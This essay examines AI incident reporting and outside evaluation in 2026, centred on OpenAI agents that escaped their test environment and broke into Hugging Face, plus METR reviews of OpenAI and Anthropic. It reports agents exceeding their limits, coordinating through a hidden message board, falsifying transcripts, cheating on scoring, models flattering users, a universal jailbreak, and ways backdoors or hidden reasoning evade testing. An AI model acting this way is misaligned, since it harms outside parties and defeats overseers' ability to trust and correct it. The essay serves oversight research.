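OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account that followed on May 2, and compared it to a good postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails.

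OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several kinds of check on the update. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding. Experienced model designers chatted with the model to judge its behaviour, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

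The automated tests looked good, and the users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company therefore had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It chose to launch it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

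The favourable user test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on such a test. The testers' doubts were more independent of the training, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether it announces updates, but it is much harder for them to check whether testers can now stop a launch, because a cancelled update normally leaves no public trace.

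The account explains the reasons for a launch unusually well, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. "We decided" could mean a product manager or the chief executive. It also leaves out how many testers had doubts and how strongly they expressed them.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its staff used. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26, is more than 35 pages long and includes a detailed timeline of what its staff had noticed before the incident.

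By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software. They were also using the server to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed both activities around that time.

On June 27, a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were again using the server as a message board, and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

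The server failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the people who responded on June 27 had already identified it. The company therefore had the most important information, but it had not reached the people best placed to act on it.

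OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Senator Josh Hawley went further in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, accusing OpenAI of knowing that the agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the evaluations continue. His accusation is a fair description of what happened on June 27, but a less fair one of July, when staff took the server offline and tried to repair it before they resumed testing.

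The changes OpenAI has promised also give some idea of what was missing. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is now adding a procedure for misbehaving models that will define what staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause an activity. This suggests these responsibilities were unclear before. Staff are also now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

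OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mainly used it on agents that write code for the company, not on research tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the people who improved the system already knew what this attack looked like.

The company evidently lacked a complete list of where the research model, its most troublesome one, was running. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off. They then found another version, which they shut down on July 29.

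OpenAI says its remedies are subject to review through its usual safety governance, and it describes the roles of the bodies at the top of its process, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. But it doesn't report what either body concluded, or whether either had heard about the warnings in May and June.

### Six days inside OpenAI

An outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and their technical contact was Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed.

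The investigators had planned to stay for two days. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected. They tried to trace a random sample of the agents' messages to these transcripts and found that the set covered only a minority of the relevant activity. A larger check by OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited them back and provided a fuller set, which raised coverage to just over 90%.

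The investigators learned only during the extra visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public might have received a less worrying report based on less than a third of the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

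They reported much less about OpenAI's own conduct. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, mostly about which models were involved and how the agents reasoned and cooperated. It did not cover the events of May, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the company investigated the incident, or whether its remedies would work.

Even so, two findings are relevant to OpenAI's testing. The creators of the hacking test estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own figures support this, since the 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

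The investigators also understood that OpenAI's scoring system did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so an agent could have received full marks using a forbidden method. Companies use such scores to judge how dangerous a model is, and a score that counts cheating as success can mislead anyone who relies on it.

The two reports differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked. The evidence doesn't clearly separate these motives. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, AI software classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring and 89 as wanting solutions. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

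OpenAI's own report is more informative than the independent one about who knew what inside the company. But the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, so legal privilege may protect much of its work.

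### Redactions and missing evidence

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It responded to drafts four times. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some numbers and some information about how the research model was trained and used.

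The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted "many important details" about the model. Both could be right, because details that hardly affect conclusions about the agents' behaviour may matter a lot to a senator who wants to know why the company built the model and let it run.

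The investigators couldn't run the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't search those systems themselves.

The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them.

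One reader of the copy posted on LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This US agency, which has no equivalent for AI companies, investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to provide evidence. The companies help establish the facts but take no part in writing the analysis. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have one less reason to resist them.

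### METR's proposal and Painter's testimony

METR had proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation on July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

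Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, perhaps by searching the training data for similar behaviour or by retraining a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would also assess whether the company's remedies address the cause.

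METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind. The investigators eventually got most of the transcripts and could interview researchers, but they could not run the main model or study how training had produced its behaviour.

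Even the full version would focus on the agents. An investigator could fully explain why a model misbehaved without finding out why on-call staff let the test continue. To learn that, someone would need to read the staff's messages from June 27 and ask what instructions they had, how many other alerts they were handling and whether stopping the test would have delayed other work.

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he argued that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter told senators that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise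 them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

Several senators supported more public reporting. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, focused on making developers pay for any damage. Liability could encourage companies to prevent incidents, but it could also make them more reluctant to let outsiders write about incidents that do occur, unless the law protected investigators' reports as it does the NTSB's.

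Painter could describe the agents, but METR had not examined OpenAI's decisions. Sam Altman could have answered questions about those decisions, but Hawley said he had declined the subcommittee's invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

A lawsuit might eventually produce the internal messages that neither report includes. On September 29, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, seeking a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case reaches discovery, the group could ask for those messages.

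### How long it took to tell people

The table shows how long people waited for news of three incidents in 2026. A dash stands for a missing date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the AI company discovered it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after an internal alert on July 19 | July 20, 9 days after the break-in began | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
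| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | — | September 10, 84 days later | By October |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | — | — | July 30, at least 91 days after the first breach |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the attack on July 16 and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. It did not yet realise that its agents were the attackers.

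OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. The weakness was in detection, since OpenAI's staff had been dealing with related misbehaviour since at least June 27 but didn't make the connection until 23 days later. OpenAI deserves some credit for its prompt announcement, although Hugging Face was already investigating and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own records.

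The 84 days in the Medicare case, which a hearing in Sydney later examined, are harder to interpret. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, its monitoring was poor but it reported the problem quickly. If it discovered the access in June, it waited almost three months to tell the Australian government. The date of discovery is therefore the most useful fact an outsider could ask for.

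Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its records or to speak up, though the timing could be a coincidence.

HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* describes a bill in Congress that would give large developers 15 days to report an incident to the government. In an emergency, the government could also order a company to shut a system down, and the company would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators.

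Companies also revise their first accounts of incidents. In July, OpenAI described the second model as a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters for governance because a review before release would not have covered a model that was never going to be released. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes other revisions and argues that they do not discredit the reporting if companies date and explain them.

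### Which failures come to light

Incidents are a biased sample of a company's decisions. Outsiders are most likely to hear about a failure when it harms someone outside the company who can detect it. Hugging Face had security staff who noticed the intruders, and ChatGPT's users could see the flattery. But when agents took control of OpenAI's internal server in late June, the direct victim was OpenAI. If the agents had gone no further, the public might never have learned about it.

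Some evidence suggests that many incidents do not become public. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a full list. The remark is anonymous and vague, but such a list would show whether the Hugging Face attack was as unusual as OpenAI claims.

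Incidents can also make a reasonable decision look careless. Suppose on-call staff receive 200 alerts in a month and allow 190 tests to continue, and one of those tests leads to a break-in. Outsiders will hear about that test but not the other 189. They can't judge the staff fairly without knowing whether the alert for that test looked any worse than the rest. Similarly, the GPT-4o testers' doubts would deserve less weight if they had raised similar doubts about every earlier update and been wrong each time.

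Judging a company by its incidents can also make its process look better than it is, because some bad decisions do no visible harm. The model may happen to behave, or no criminal may think to ask it the right question. A company that searches its old records and publishes what it finds, as Anthropic did, may appear more dangerous than one that never searches.

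## What can outside reviewers check when the company chooses the evidence?

Outside reviewers can examine a model or a safety argument before anything goes wrong, but the company usually chooses what they see.

Reviewers may do any of three different jobs. If the developer of M, the imaginary model, invited some in, they could test M itself, perhaps by asking it to break into a practice computer network. They could read the company's written argument that M is safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it. Or they could check whether staff followed the safety framework by comparing emails and logs with the company's rules.

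A good result in one job is weak evidence about the others. For example, M might fail to break into the network even though the company's written argument is poor. METR, which has published many outside reviews, has mostly tested models and assessed arguments, so its work is more useful for judging whether safeguards are adequate than whether companies follow their own rules.

### How a test can miss a danger

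In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. If testers have too little of any of these, they can get a false negative, meaning they miss a dangerous capability the model has. The company can then release the model with an outside test that seems to show it is safe.

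Testers with "black-box" access can send requests to a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Those with "grey-box" access can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may be able to retrain it on their own data. Those with "white-box" access can inspect and alter all of its internal calculations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

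Suppose M gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers with black-box access who send 500 requests have about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of seeing no dangerous answer. If they have time to send 5,000, the chance falls below 1%. If they can see the probabilities behind M's answers, they may be able to estimate how often it gives dangerous ones from far fewer requests. But they would probably still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, because they would have to guess the input.

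Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. If M refuses to explain how to make a weapon, testers can't easily tell whether it is unable to or was trained to refuse. They need a version without that training to find out.

Testers who don't have enough information about a model may use it badly and so underestimate it. Developers often write software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, which can greatly improve its results. If testers don't know how the company's own software works, they may conclude that the model can't do something the company's staff see it do every day. A company can reduce this risk by telling testers about its own results. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal findings did not contradict METR's, but testers often have no way to verify such statements.

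Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. Even with more time, the company may keep changing the model, so testers may assess a version that it never releases.

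Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly general, with some detail about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater capabilities |
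| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

The time allowed for the two Claude evaluations fell short of even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the EU code, but acknowledge that others could read it differently. They also think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. Companies may disagree, since testers can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry one company's ideas to another.

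### A jailbreak and an untested repair

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The institute considered it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI planned to sell it to the general public anyway and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. After six hours of work, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests.

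OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified. The institute had established that an earlier set of safeguards was weak, but it could not properly test the final version, so it could not tell whether the fix worked.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be strong, and that OpenAI watched for suspicious users and banned them. His criticism seems fair, because OpenAI chose the testers who cleared the final version and reported their findings itself. Letting the institute repeat a six-hour attack would probably not have delayed the launch by much. If the second attempt had failed, that would have been useful evidence, though not proof that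 no jailbreak remained.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no reliable measurement

METR had better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR says OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the model.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours,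 with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

METR published its summary under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers can be fairly confident that METR meant what it published,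 but less confident that the public would have learned of a worse result.

The model's misbehaviour also somewhat reassured METR, because the model had misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had caught and shared the incidents. METR said it might worry more if future models showed less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to hide it.

The attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, began fifteen days after METR's summary appeared. OpenAI was slow to catch it, which is a reason to be careful about being reassured by the incidents a company does catch, though the attack doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about self-improvement. METR's summary doesn't mention the agents' message board, which OpenAI's staff had noticed in May, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had told METR about it.

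### METR's first review of an Anthropic report

A reviewer of a company's written safety argument can ask why the company believes a model is safe, which testing the model can't reveal. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial version of what later became its risk reports, arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions taken on the model's own initiative. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that October, about ten weeks after the formal review began.

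METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also received sample data from tests of the model's alignment and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR had at least one source outside the company, because Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4.

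An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, and the final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Two of the remaining significant problems concerned deception. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide bad motives during complicated tasks, partly because it would need to reason about them in writing. METR replied that a model could learn not to write such thoughts down, especially if training had discouraged this. METR also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested without showing this in its reasoning, which would make the alignment tests less informative.

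The third problem was that Anthropic had not explained its basis for judging how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or tamper with the training data of later models. That difficulty depends largely on Anthropic's precautions, so an outsider can't determine it by testing the model.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

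METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, which helps readers who cannot see the redacted text. It found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that the reasons for them were acceptable. Some of the redacted information mattered to METR's conclusions, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. Anthropic added a general description of that information to the public version at METR's suggestion.

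### What rested on Anthropic's word

METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests. Another was that Anthropic knew of no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

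METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. This is weak support for the company's answers, because an employee who doesn't know about a problem can't contradict a claim that it doesn't exist.

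One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic deserves credit for checking. But the evidence came from records that METR could not search, so METR would not have found the error if Anthropic had repeated its first answer.

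METR could not verify the computing estimate either. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports of anyone breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks. This was the closest METR came to checking whether staff had followed the rules, and it had to accept the company's answer.

### Right conclusion, poor evidence

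In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, and it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR published reviews of two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and explained how the reviews differed. Outsiders can therefore see some of what changed after the reviewers commented, which a single final review would not have shown.

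METR's next review was harsher. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the survey too small, its questions badly framed and its answer options too coarse. Earlier METR research had found that people give unreliable answers to questions of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work.

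METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

That evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but not its decision to release the model in February, because nobody had it then. Anthropic may have had other good reasons for the release. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the case rested substantially on non-public evidence. This time METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

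Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now scored too well on the best tests for the results to be informative. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review.

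METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes a review of the misalignment section on October 20 and one of the automated research section on November 5. thezvi wrote in a heading, apparently about the October review, that METR questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had reached a similar verdict in May. Reviewers can reasonably accept a conclusion whose supporting argument they find weak, but only if they have other evidence for it, as METR did in May. Readers should look for such evidence before they are reassured by METR's agreement.

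### The public report and the private one

By November, METR had read the public and private versions of the August report. In a separate assessment, it had studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

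*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

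The number two matters because it is Anthropic's own danger threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company reaches this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

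The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the omission. This is probably the best example so far of what a reviewer with private access can add.

METR's own estimate is harder for outsiders to assess. It judged that in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to specify, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold. She may be right, but METR's central figures don't establish that. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone made progress roughly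 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold also depends on which period counts as the normal pace.

Readers can't settle this question because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

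Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a better argument than most appeals to secrecy, because speed is the danger in question. It also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged. A second group of reviewers with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the redacted material public.

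### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR reviewed companies rather than individual models before release. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could read the internal models' raw reasoning and learned how staff used and monitored AI.

The companies controlled much of the evidence in METR's public report, but not its conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could reveal in the public report. They had no right to approve that report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

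METR described these terms as an improvement on earlier arrangements under which companies had to approve certain reports. But the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June again required OpenAI's approval.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The public report contains less than METR knew. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed nothing else important, but they did remove some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal. A reader who trusts METR can rely on its conclusions without assuming that the report is complete.

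A more serious weakness is that any company could leave silently until it had approved the release of its information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading alarming private reports, the public would have seen only the four less alarming cases. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms allowed it. Outsiders also couldn't conclude anything from a company's absence, because they couldn't tell whether it had left or had never taken part.

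### Did good relations soften the report?

A commenter on METR's summary of the report argued that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need its evaluations. METR's own statement partly supports this. METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, but it stood by its conclusions.

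Leaving out poorly supported criticism is normally good practice, but it creates a bias if METR held praise to a lower standard. Readers can't check this without the private reports.

Other evidence suggests that the relationship's influence on reviewers has limits. The main conclusion was unflattering to the four companies. METR has also sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. This is some evidence that companies don't stop inviting critical reviewers, though it comes from only one company.

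The pressure on METR probably comes less from money than from its need for access to companies' models. According to KSL, METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts free use of companies' models, for its own research as well as for evaluations, and it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

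Good relations with the companies seem most likely to have affected what the report reveals about each one. METR avoided comparing the four companies, so the report is much better evidence that the industry had a problem than that any one of them was managing it well.

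## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An evaluator inside a company can notice missing evidence and ask for it the same day. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies in this way. Under the agreements that followed, an "embedded evaluator" can be someone who works almost as a colleague, or someone who studies one question with a list of approved contacts.

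### From the pledges to the agreements

On September 12, Dario Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators and called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, the evaluators were the first step in his plan. Reuters reported that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said they should also have "editorial independence".

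Evaluators need the company to promise them both access and editorial freedom, and it can grant either one without the other. An evaluator with full access might not be allowed to publish anything, and one that is free to publish might have seen too little to report much.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One of the two said the parties had also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

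Reuters' sources were anonymous, and Anthropic disputed part of the account. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Both replies are compatible with most of Reuters' account, since a right to remove confidential information can amount to strict control if the company decides what is confidential.

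Earlier agreements gave the companies a good deal of control over what METR published. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

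### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

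Evaluators may not examine customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Lack of customer data hardly limits an evaluator who is studying how the company makes decisions. Lack of privileged information could be a greater limit, because a company often asks its lawyers to lead the investigation of a serious incident. Architecture can also matter for safety, since some designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its designs. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

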